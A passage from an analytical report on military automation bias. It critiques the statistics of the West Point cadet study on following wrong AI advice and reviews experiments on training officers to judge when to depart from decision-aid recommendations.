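| Changed their answer, all rounds with advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of analysed rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Rejected right AI advice, share of analysed rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Adjusted probability of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

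The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 such rounds, close to the 516 in the analysis. The AI would have been wrong in about half of them. As a share of that half, the cadets' 20 errors are about 8 percent and the public's 143 errors about 18 percent.

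Kahn and colleagues get almost the same figures, 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, from a statistical model that uses only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap.

### What counts as rejecting right advice

The 44 and 45 percent figures need even more care. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, the 229 counted rejections make up nearly nine in ten of those rounds. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so they are unlikely to have needed correcting that often. The count must include many rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change. A participant who never changed an answer would score about 50 percent on this measure,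 so both groups were close to its upper limit.

Two groups can have the same "rejection" rate even if one accepts a larger share of the corrections it needs. In an invented example, two groups each receive right advice in 100 rounds. The first starts with 80 right answers and accepts 10 of the 20 corrections it needs. The second starts with 60 right answers and accepts 10 of the 40 it needs. Both leave 90 answers unchanged, so their "rejection" rates are the same, although the first accepted half of the needed corrections and the second a quarter. The cadets did better than the public in practice, so they too may have accepted a larger share of the corrections they needed, despite the similar rates.

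Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. They also say that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more open to correct advice. These counts are too ambiguous to support either conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it, rather than because they distrusted the system.

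### Better judgment or fewer changes of mind?

The cadets appeared to reject more wrong advice than the public did without rejecting more right advice, which would suggest they were better at telling the two apart. But they also changed their answers less often overall, in 14 percent of rounds with advice compared with the public's 23 percent. Someone who ignores all advice will avoid following wrong advice without any skill at judging it.

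Ignoring advice usually means losing some good advice too. The measure of rejected right advice should show that loss, but it combines cases where the cadets refused the advice with cases where they agreed with it. So the drop in following wrong advice, with no visible change in rejecting right advice, is only partial evidence that the cadets were better at telling good advice from bad as well as more willing to depart from it.

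The design also meant that participants lost nothing on average by ignoring the AI, because it was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. If they ignored a tool as accurate as the best one in DASH-3, they would reject far more good recommendations than bad ones.

Skill at the task also matters. A cadet who recognises the tail of an enemy aircraft can reject the adviser's answer of "friendly" without judging the adviser itself. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively.

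### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's education helps explain the result, though they say they can't prove it. Cadets learn about military technology and decision-making whatever their degree, and the academy's theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence, because nobody randomly assigned the cadets to training or tested them before and after it. The academy also selects its students, so they might have done just as well when they arrived.

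The groups also differed in gender, education and nationality. Women made up 28 percent of the cadets and 57 percent of the public group, and 59 percent of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36 percent of the public. The public group came from nine countries. The surveys were three years apart, and ChatGPT appeared in that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because identifying an aircraft does not require knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for the first answer, but the decision to accept an algorithm's correction could well depend on what people had learned about AI between the surveys.

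The statistical model addresses some of these objections. After adjustment for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 percent lower than the public's. But five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, and the model did not adjust for nationality. There was also no detectable link between a person's background in AI and following wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that learning about AI explains the gap between cadets and the public.

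Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Even if education explains the result, a sergeant or reservist who hasn't had it may respond to advice differently.

### A little knowledge of AI

In the original survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same aircraft task to about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of the nine countries. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid its advice, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between.

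They scored each person's background in AI by combining a short quiz with questions about programming, everyday use of AI products and exposure to the subject. By their model's estimate, people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent as scores increased, then fell to 16 percent among those with the highest scores.

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know just enough to be overconfident. But the curve includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, and people who change their answers more often will usually accept more good advice and more bad advice. The peak is also estimated from few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index where the highest score was 0.86.

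An analysis in the appendix comes closer to testing whether people can tell good advice from bad. It covers changes of answer that were either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of these changes that were corrections rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as background in AI increased. This suggests that knowledge of AI may help people who are weak at the task choose which advice to take.

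The cadets' AI background scores averaged 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the young, educated public group, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets were further along the curve. But the two studies weighted the parts of the score differently, so 0.41 cannot be placed exactly on the earlier study's curve. The model of the cadets' errors also tested only for a steady rise or fall with AI background, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

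If knowledge causes the rise and fall, a short introduction to AI could make a complete beginner rely on it more. The survey can't show whether it does, because it compared different people at one moment instead of following anyone through a course. Experiments that assign people to training could test this better.

### Evidence of testing and the source of advice

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. The public's rates were nearly the same in both cases, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

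Kahn and colleagues calculated these rates on a different basis from the 14 and 23 percent in the table and do not explain the change. On the new basis, both groups' overall rates are about half as high. The lower rates are useful for comparing kinds of adviser but are not comparable with the overall rates in the table.

Giving more weight to extensively tested advisers brought no benefit in this experiment, because they were wrong as often as the others. It is still sensible to give more weight to a system that has passed its tests, but doing so does not help a person identify which of its recommendations are bad. For example, an officer who trusts a planning tool because of its test record still has to notice when it has failed to account for the weather.

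Skill at the task could explain this pattern too. In the nine-country survey, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers about 20 percent of the time when the AI had been extensively tested and 16 percent when it was still being tested. People with low scores changed their answers at about the same rate for both AIs. The cadets may have noticed the adviser's record because they were good enough at identifying aircraft to be selective about help.

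The cadets changed their answers about as often with AI advice (6.5 percent of rounds) as with human advice (6.1 percent). The public changed theirs more often with both, in 12.1 percent of rounds with AI advice and 11.1 percent with human advice. This suggests that the cadets' resistance to advice had little to do with AI in particular.

The cadets had mixed opinions of AI. By a margin of about 7 percentage points, more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed by about 27 points. Cadets were also more likely than the public to call AI dangerous, but they were more enthusiastic about its benefits.

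### What officers say they trust

Senior officers also say that accuracy matters to them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted the technology in each. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision, regulation, degree of human control and effect on casualties.

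On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 at the highest number of deaths. International regulation raised trust, but trust did not clearly depend on which other countries had adopted the technology.

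Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that military personnel uncritically defer to machines. The results do show that officers consider more than whether a system uses AI. But the officers had no recommendation to accept or reject. They rated descriptions that stated the precision and the casualties, and in a real operation a staff may have to decide before it knows either.

The trust that officers report on questionnaires may also be a poor guide to what they do. Lushenko warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023) that officers can approve the use of technology they don't trust. According to Kahn and colleagues, military participants in Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how forces should use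 and supervise it.

### Approving a strike and ignoring a label

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily on the advice of human intelligence officers than on advice from software. The gap was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

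The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. In their abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, they call the result algorithm aversion and say that explanations encouraged users to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

These results measure how often people approved strikes, not how often they were right to. Preferring a human officer's word is an error only if the software is at least as reliable. Adding detail improves decisions only if it makes people approve more justified strikes without approving more unjustified ones. The Israeli participants may have cared more than the West Point cadets about who gave the advice because a strike can kill civilians, while the cadets only had to name an aircraft.

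Officer cadets in Australia seemed to ignore the software altogether. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 81 cadets played a gunner protecting a patrol. Each cadet watched 12 short clips of a person approaching and could shoot by clicking a mouse. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels like those object-recognition software produces.

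Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. Correct labels gave no detectable help even where cadets needed it. In one set of clips, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. The published coefficients imply that, in the clearer footage, cadets made the right decision about 93 percent of the time when the person had a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the person had a camera and the right decision was to hold fire.

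With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Dobos and colleagues also told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, and they suggest that this warning may have led some cadets to disregard the labels. The experiment had no group without the warning, so its effect is unknown. The labels described objects but did not recommend whether to shoot, so a cadet could accept that an object was a camera and still misjudge the person's intent.

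### From naming an aircraft to making a plan

The West Point task had only two possible answers, so participants never had to come up with their own alternative. The task therefore doesn't measure h, the chance that the operator's own plan succeeds.

The study also did not let cadets accept most of the advice and correct the rest, whereas a planner can keep a recommended route but change its timing. Every participant answered before receiving advice. The experiments on the order of advice suggest that a staff that sees the software's list of options first may find it harder to think independently.

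The cadets could check the easier answers by comparing features visible on the screen with a guide. A plan is harder to check this way because its main flaw may be something it omits. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure failures to act when a system gives no prompt.

The adviser's errors were random, so participants could not learn when it tended to fail and reject its advice in those cases. The aircraft task may therefore underestimate how well skilled users can tell good advice from bad when they know the software's weaknesses.

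Kahn and colleagues propose similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, members of other services, and mid- or late-career officers. Some of these people have far more planning experience than cadets, but an aircraft-identification task would give them little chance to use it.

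## Which training improves the judgement of when to depart?

The West Point comparison did not show whether training explains the cadets' results, but a few other experiments have tried to measure the effects of training. Their results suggest that practice at finding the weak points in an assessment and first-hand experience of the software's errors work better than general warnings. The evidence is thin, because the groups were small and most final tests came within hours or days of the training.

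Useful training has to make operators better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, or adjust how readily they depart to suit the software's accuracy. A study can distinguish these effects only if it counts departures from right recommendations as well as from wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how to display AI advice, shows how a single score can mislead. The AI was right in 75 percent of trials. As the display became more detailed, the share of trials in which people rightly followed or rightly overrode the advice rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. The score rose because people became more willing to follow an AI that was usually right, although they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

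### Assuming that the favoured assessment is wrong

In the early 1990s, the U.S. Army paid a research company, Cognitive Technologies, to study how officers make sense of a battlefield. *Training Metacognitive Skills for Situation Assessment* (Freeman and Cohen, 1994) describes interviews with 33 majors and lieutenant colonels. The officers usually recognised a familiar pattern first, then checked and corrected their interpretation if doing so was worth the time.

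Officers can use three questions, which Freeman and Cohen call the "quick test", to decide whether examining their first reading of a situation is worth the time. They ask whether there is time before they have to commit, whether a mistake would be serious, and whether the situation is unfamiliar or something about it looks wrong. If the answer to any of these is no, they act on the first reading.

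Otherwise the officer critiques it. Suppose a planner expects an enemy attack in the south, where the enemy has the best roads and supplies and has recently won ground. The planner looks for three kinds of fault:

- Gaps: if an attack is coming in the south, why has nobody seen artillery moving there?
- Conflicts: the enemy's best commander and river-crossing troops are in the north.
- Unreliable assumptions: troops seen moving south could still turn north.

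The planner then corrects the assessment by collecting more information, recalling relevant facts or changing an assumption. Treating the northern force as a diversion, for example, resolves the conflict but adds a new assumption, which the planner has to check.

Cohen's team taught officers to find hidden assumptions with an exercise called the crystal ball. An officer picks an assessment, however certain it seems, and imagines that an infallible crystal ball has shown it to be wrong. The officer has to explain how that could be. The instructor keeps ruling out each explanation and asking for another until the class has a good range of them.

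In one class, an officer was sure that the enemy would cross a river at a shallow, well-hidden point. The exercise produced nine ways he could be wrong. For example, the enemy might see his troops moving there and go elsewhere, might cross by air, or might not need to cross at all. Officers then decide whether to dismiss each possibility as implausible, send someone to check, change the plan, prepare a fallback or accept the risk.

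The training also includes the reverse exercise, in which officers assume their assessment is right despite evidence against it. If the enemy bombs a bridge on the route they expect it to take, they might reason that it has better bridging equipment than anyone thought, or that it bombed the bridge by mistake. This exercise matters as much as the other because an officer who can only find faults will abandon good assessments along with bad ones.

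The same exercise works on plans. In the bridge problem, the staff would assume that the brigade had tried the recommended south bridge and failed to take the town by noon. They would then suggest reasons, which might include an ambush, a traffic jam or a second demolished bridge. Next, they would assume that the plan had worked despite the ambush risk, perhaps because the enemy had too few troops to cover the road. They would finish with a list of facts to check, which is more useful than a general distrust of the software.

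### What 90 minutes of training changed

Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, tested critical thinking training in a study of 37 Army officers. Twenty-nine officers at Fort Lewis had 90 minutes of training. Eight at Fort Riley spent the same 90 minutes assessing other scenarios and taking psychological tests.

Before and after this, the officers worked through problems about the invasion of an imaginary island. Each problem gave some facts and an assessment drawn from them, for example that the islanders would support an American invasion force. Officers rated how far they agreed with the assessment and explained why, then read new information and rated it again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a retired lieutenant general. The problems involved no software, but judging a written assessment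 is fairly close to judging one on a screen.

After the training, 25 percent of the trained officers' arguments were neutral, counting neither for nor against the assessment, compared with 39 percent of the untrained officers' arguments. The trained officers did not give significantly more arguments, and the experts did not rate their arguments significantly better. The trained officers who had given the most arguments beforehand increased their number of arguments the most, so the method may help novices less.

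On two of the eight problems, the trained officers' ratings were significantly closer to the general's than the untrained officers' ratings were. On a third, the two groups differed significantly, again with the trained officers leaning in his direction. Trained officers agreed more than untrained ones with an assessment that the general strongly supported, and less with one that he rejected. This suggests that they were better at telling sound assessments from unsound ones, because officers who had simply become more suspicious would have agreed less with both.

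The problem about the islanders' loyalty is weaker evidence. The trained officers averaged 4.32 out of 5 for accuracy, against 3.63 for the untrained. They were also less confident, averaging 0.68 against 1.38 on a scale that measured how far a rating was from "don't know". In each group, the accuracy and confidence scores add up to 5, allowing for rounding, which happens only if the general's rating was "don't know". So the higher accuracy and the lower confidence are the same result. Officers who had come to doubt everything would have scored just as well as officers who had good reason to doubt in this case.

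The comparison has other weaknesses. Each officer saw only half of the problems after the training, so about 18 officers answered each problem, apparently including just four untrained ones. The untrained group came from a different base and had served an average of three years longer. The general's ratings are also an uncertain standard, since he and a second expert differed by an average of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale.

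Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, report two larger experiments at Navy schools. Officers watched a simulated display from a warship's combat centre and judged whether approaching aircraft and ships were hostile. At Newport, Rhode Island, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training and 20 had none. At Monterey, California, 35 officers from all four services had about four hours of training over two sessions, including simulator practice, with no untrained group.

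At each pause in the simulation, the trained officers at Newport found an average of 1.4 pieces of evidence against an assessment, while the untrained officers found 0.9. In one of the two test scenarios, 77 percent of the trained officers agreed with the retired naval officer who had designed it, compared with 43 percent of the untrained. In the other scenario, training made no difference. At Monterey, agreement rose from 60 to 81 percent in one scenario and did not change in the other. The rise was statistically reliable at only one of the three pauses, and some of it may have come from practice with the simulator.

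These results do not show whether training made officers better at telling hostile contacts from harmless ones or only more reluctant to call any contact hostile. In the Newport scenario that showed a benefit, the approaching contact was either helping with a search and rescue or using it as cover for an attack. Untrained officers were more likely to call it hostile than trained officers or the expert. Officers who had only become more reluctant to call anything hostile would also have improved in that scenario, but they might do worse against a real attack.

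The trained officers at Newport were also about twice as likely as the others to state in advance what would make them open fire (13 percent at each pause, against 6 percent). This suggests a way to act on doubt without departing from a recommendation. The staff could accept the recommendation to use the south bridge but state beforehand what sign of an ambush would make them turn back.

### When checking the software is worth the time

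None of these officers had software recommending an answer. In 1997, Cohen, Parasuraman and other researchers extended the approach to decision aids. Cohen and colleagues describe its use in the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a programme to develop a decision aid for helicopter crews. In the model, trust is a judgment about particular conditions, so a pilot might trust the aid's routes over open country but not over a city. Pilots learn to monitor how reliable the aid's conclusions are, then decide how closely to check them based on their trust in the aid, the stakes and the time available.

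The earlier example of bad weather, in which the software was wrong in 25 of 40 bad-weather problems but only 5 of the other 960, shows why the conditions matter. Suppose that a ten-minute check catches four in five errors and raises no false alarms, and that the operator's own plan then works half the time. In bad weather, checking raises the chance of success by

(25/40) × 0.8 × 0.5 = 25 percentage points.

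In other weather, checking a plan adds about 0.2 points to the chance of success. If a ten-minute delay lowers that chance by 2 points, the operator should check the bad-weather plans and accept the rest.

This kind of training directly targets operators' ability to tell sound recommendations from faulty ones, because it gives them a specific reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. However, Cohen and colleagues give no results for the pilots. The approach also depends on knowing where the software fails, and nobody has a record of failures yet for a new system.

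### Experiencing the software's failures

Trainers can also let operators see the software fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested this with 23 engineering students in Berlin, who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Software raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by calling up readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

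The researchers told all the students that the software could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, the software missed two of the ten faults for about half of the students and worked perfectly for the others. In the test, it handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Eighty percent of the students who had only been warned overlooked that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had also experienced failures.

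The software missed another fault soon afterwards. This time only 22 percent of the warned-only group overlooked it, close to the 18 percent in the other group. Experiencing one real failure seems to have made the warned-only group better at catching faults the software missed, which the warning had not done.

The benefit did not carry over to a different kind of error. At the end of the test, the software gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people practised with wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. They checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more when no alarm had sounded. Likewise, a targeting crew that has seen the software recommend the wrong weapon may check later weapon recommendations but still miss a launcher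 that the software failed to label.

Checking was important but not always enough. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49 percent for students who followed it. But a fifth of the students who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites a definition of good reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. These students had the evidence but failed to use it, so exercises should make trainees say what a reading implies as well as look it up.

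Experiencing missed alarms clearly made the students more watchful. But the researchers did not measure how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so the students may not have become better at telling wrong diagnoses from correct ones. In a later experiment, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed. Failures affected people more strongly than a run of good performance did. Failures are therefore a powerful teaching tool, but a few dramatic ones could leave operators too suspicious of a system that is usually right.

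### Is a warning enough?

The Berlin experiment is the best test of whether warning people about automation bias protects them. All the students were warned, and most of those who received only the warning overlooked the first fault that the system missed. The experiment had no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped a little, but it was not enough.

More specific instruction has had some success. Around 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues trained students on automation bias and the errors it causes, then gave them a simulated flight task. The training reduced how often they followed wrong directives, but not how often they missed problems that the software had failed to report. Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, so a second person at the console is not a reliable safeguard.

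*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, is more pessimistic and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals. This is fair in that no course has eliminated the problem, but the result for wrong directives suggests that instruction has some effect.

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues also found that people made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability could make people check more carefully, which would improve discrimination. It could also push them towards whichever choice is easier to defend, which would only move the threshold.

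A warning can also do harm if it makes people ignore correct advice, which may explain why the Australian cadets seemed to disregard the software's labels.

### Practising good habits and learning how AI works

In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) made participants practise good habits instead of showing them failures. Participants gathered evidence about ship movements with help from a machine-learning aid. At first they had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Later they could choose how much evidence to collect and how often to use the aid.

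Once the trainees had the choice, they collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still did better than in trials without the aid, so the habit partly survived. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the practice, because the aid would probably have helped untrained people too. Better overall performance also does not show that the trainees had learned which of the aid's outputs to reject.

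Courses in AI literacy teach how the technology works. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 members of the public played a language model going through its training, while 133 others had a different lesson. The role-players scored higher on AI literacy afterwards, averaging 55.2 against 51.4. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups (from 5.13 to 4.70 and from 4.91 to 4.54, respectively), possibly because both lessons discussed AI's limitations.

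Learning more about AI did not lower trust noticeably more than hearing about its limits did. Neither the quiz nor the trust questionnaire measured whether people could pick out a bad recommendation. Evaluating a military course with only those two measures would also leave it unclear whether students could do so.

### Training for newer systems

It is unclear whether any armed force has run a controlled trial of reliance training with current language-model planning tools. The lessons from older experiments are still useful, but some are harder to apply to newer systems.

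A trainee using a tool as accurate as the best one in DASH-3 would have few errors to learn from, about three bad plans in 100. Trainers could add errors, as the Berlin researchers did when they made their software miss a fifth of the practice faults. But a trainee who practises with software that is right 80 percent of the time learns to expect odds of 4 to 1 in its favour, when the real odds are about 32 to 1. The trainee would then depart from its recommendations on evidence about an eighth as strong as it should be. One remedy is to use many planted errors to teach what failures look like, then finish with a long run at the real error rate.

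Language models also fail in ways that are harder to demonstrate than a silent alarm, such as the omissions that *MA-Bench* found in mission analyses. The crystal ball exercise looks well suited to finding omissions, because officers have to think of causes of failure that are missing from the plan. This makes it worth testing on machine-written plans, since the officers in Cohen's experiments judged assessments written by people.

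*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching users how language models go wrong, such as by giving explanations that are inconsistent or don't reflect how they reached their answers. It also suggests replacing benchmark scores with plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform. For a planning staff, such a summary might cover travel times, supply estimates and enemy reactions separately. This would give operators the kind of knowledge they need under the 1997 trust model, but the proposal still needs a trial.

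The table compares the approaches by what researchers measured.

| Training | Trainees and comparison | Main result | Discrimination or threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking, Army | 29 trained officers and 8 untrained | Closer to the expert on 2 of 8 problems | Some sign of better discrimination |
| Critical thinking, Navy schools | 40 trained officers and 20 untrained; 35 officers before and after | Closer to the expert in one of two scenarios at each school | Could be either |
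| Learning when an aid is reliable | Helicopter pilots | No reported results | Aims at discrimination |
| Experiencing missed alarms | 23 students, all warned, about half exposed to failures | 18% overlooked the first missed fault, against 80% with a warning only; no effect on following a wrong diagnosis | More checking; effect on discrimination unknown |
| Instruction on automation bias | Students, alone or in pairs | Followed fewer wrong directives, but missed as many unreported problems | Could be either |
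| Required evidence gathering | People tracking ships, compared with trials without the aid | Better performance, with part of the habit kept | Unknown |
| Role-playing a language model | 141 trained members of the public and 133 with another lesson | Higher AI literacy; trust fell in both groups | Unknown |

### How long the effects last, and what an update does

These experiments followed people for a very short time. The Army officers took their final test straight after the training, the Berlin students took theirs the same day, and the officers at Monterey took theirs in a later session of a two-week programme. In Berlin, the extra monitoring did not detectably decline over the first nine faults of a 100-minute test, but a staff may use the same tool for months without seeing a serious error.

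Cohen and colleagues called for research on how long the effects of their training last, and said officers might forget the method or fail to use it in the confusion of battle. Some of the officers they trained wanted the Army to teach it early in a career, before other habits set in. *Critical Thinking Training for Army Officers* (Fischer, Spiker and Riedel, 2009) reports that the Army's staff college later built a different set of critical-thinking skills into its common course. Repeated teaching is a sensible response to forgetting, but researchers still need to measure its effect on later decisions.

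A software update can make a helpful habit of departing from recommendations harmful. For example, one fix could have raised the DASH-2 tool's share of viable recommendations from about 70 percent to over 90 percent. Suppose an operator departs from half of the unviable recommendations and a tenth of the viable ones, and the operator's own plans work 48 percent of the time. Before the fix, these departures raise the overall success rate by about 3.6 percentage points. Once 90 percent of recommendations are viable, the same behaviour lowers it by about 2.3 points. The operator can still distinguish viable from unviable recommendations as well as before, but now departs too readily.

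Knowledge of specific faults can go out of date even faster. Suppose an update fixes the weather problem. If the officer in the bad-weather example still replaces all 40 plans, the net gain of about 4 missions becomes a net loss of about 21.

Operators may instead trust new functions too much. The Berlin students did not transfer their caution from alarms to diagnoses, so a crew that has learned to check a system's target labels may accept its first machine-written plans too easily. The crystal ball exercise should lose less of its value after an update than a list of known faults would, because it depends on the plan, not on the software version. Operators still need the new version's error rates to set their threshold. They also need practice with failures of any function that has changed.

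## Can operators keep the skill of planning without the system?

An officer who rightly doubts a recommendation still needs to produce a better plan. The break-even condition represents this ability as h, the chance that the operator's own plan succeeds. If the software is right 90 percent of the time and the operator's plans work 48 percent of the time, as in DASH-3, the operator must be about 10 times as likely to depart from a wrong recommendation as from a right one to break even. If the operator gets out of practice and h falls to 30 percent, that ratio rises to 21. The operator may be as willing to overrule the software as before, and as good at spotting its errors, but their own plans now fail more often.

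### How experienced people think of a plan

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fire commanders make decisions. The commanders usually thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*). The commanders recognised a familiar kind of fire, thought of an action that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the action, and they moved on to another only if they could not easily fix the first. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making.

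This skill relies on a large memory of past situations. The fire commanders had built theirs over more than ten years of real and imagined fires, and strong chess players need about a decade of serious play to learn the patterns they use.

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, was more sceptical of experts than Klein, but they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. Situations must follow regular patterns, and people need enough practice and feedback to learn those patterns. Military planning meets these conditions only partly. Travel times and artillery ranges are fairly regular, but an enemy commander's choices are less predictable. Most officers plan few real operations, so they depend on exercises for practice and on instructors for feedback.

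People who mostly review machine-made plans get only some of this practice. They can still imagine how a plan would unfold, but the software has already assessed the situation and proposed an action. Kahneman and Klein note that expertise is often limited to particular tasks. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud. An officer could likewise become good at correcting drafts without learning to plan from scratch. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, so officers may not notice that their planning has got worse.

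*The Recognition-Primed Decision Model* (Ross, Klein and colleagues, 2004) applies Klein's account of decision-making to military staffs. The commander picks one course of action early, and the staff tests and improves it instead of developing three. In a Swedish experiment cited in the paper, division-level planning groups worked about 20 percent faster with a version of this method, and their plans were somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation. Officers who tried the method at Fort Leavenworth in 2003 estimated that it took at least 30 percent less time than the standard process. Some of the paper's writers developed the method, and the 30 percent figure is only the participants' impression.

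They accept that commanders who lack experience of the type of mission will produce worse plans this way, but say the same is true of the standard process. An experienced commander could have a workable idea within minutes, before anyone opens the software's option list, but a commander who has spent years choosing from such lists might not.

### Practice in the classroom

Tactical decision games let officers practise much more often than full exercises do. *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool* (Biggs and Anderson, 2025) describes the usual form, in which players read about a tactical situation, write orders under some time pressure and then hear experts debate the solutions. The *Marine Corps Gazette* has published such problems for decades.

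Biggs and Anderson describe five ways to teach with the games or score them, from the simplest to the most demanding. The table shows how an instructor might use each with the bridge problem.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Illustration | The instructor explains each part of a finished order for the crossing |
| Checkbox | Students write an order, and the instructor checks that it covers the engineers, the artillery and the noon deadline |
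| Expert matching | Students choose from several crossing plans, then compare their choice with the experts' |
| Cognitive probing | The instructor asks what would change if rain raised the river |
| Expert debate | Experienced officers write their own plans and argue about them |

Expert matching is the easiest way to score judgment in large classes. But if the listed answers include only the two bridges, a student who thinks of the mill cannot propose it. The open-ended methods give better practice in going beyond an option list, but they need a skilled instructor. Biggs and Anderson acknowledge that there is little evidence that decision games develop thinking skills, and that nobody yet knows how far any improvement carries over to combat.

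A few studies have measured the effects of similar training. In the U.S. Army's "Think Like a Commander" drills, officers watch a short video of a tactical problem and list what a commander should consider before deciding. They then discuss the problem with an instructor and compare their lists with one from experts. *Assessment of the Think Like a Commander Training Program* (Shadrick and Lussier, 2004) followed 24 captains through seven drills. Their average score rose from 6.2 to 10.3 out of 16, even though the time limit fell from 15 minutes to three.

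The captains scored themselves, but an expert who checked their lists also found a clear improvement. But the study had no untrained group, and everyone did the drills in the same order. Shadrick and Lussier did not test whether the captains later made better plans. Listing more considerations might still help an officer notice what a machine-written plan has left out.

Shadrick, Lussier and Fultz (2007), in *Accelerating the Development of Adaptive Performance*, gave three of these problems to 143 officers without training them first. Officers who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan identified 40 percent of the experts' points, compared with 33 percent for the others. Lieutenant colonels averaged 39 percent, while the trained captains had reached 65 percent in their last drill.

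That comparison probably overstates the benefit of the drills. The captains had already scored 39 percent in their first drill, after an introduction to the themes that experts consider and with five more minutes than the untrained officers had. Some of the captains' advantage may therefore come from knowing what kind of answer would score well.

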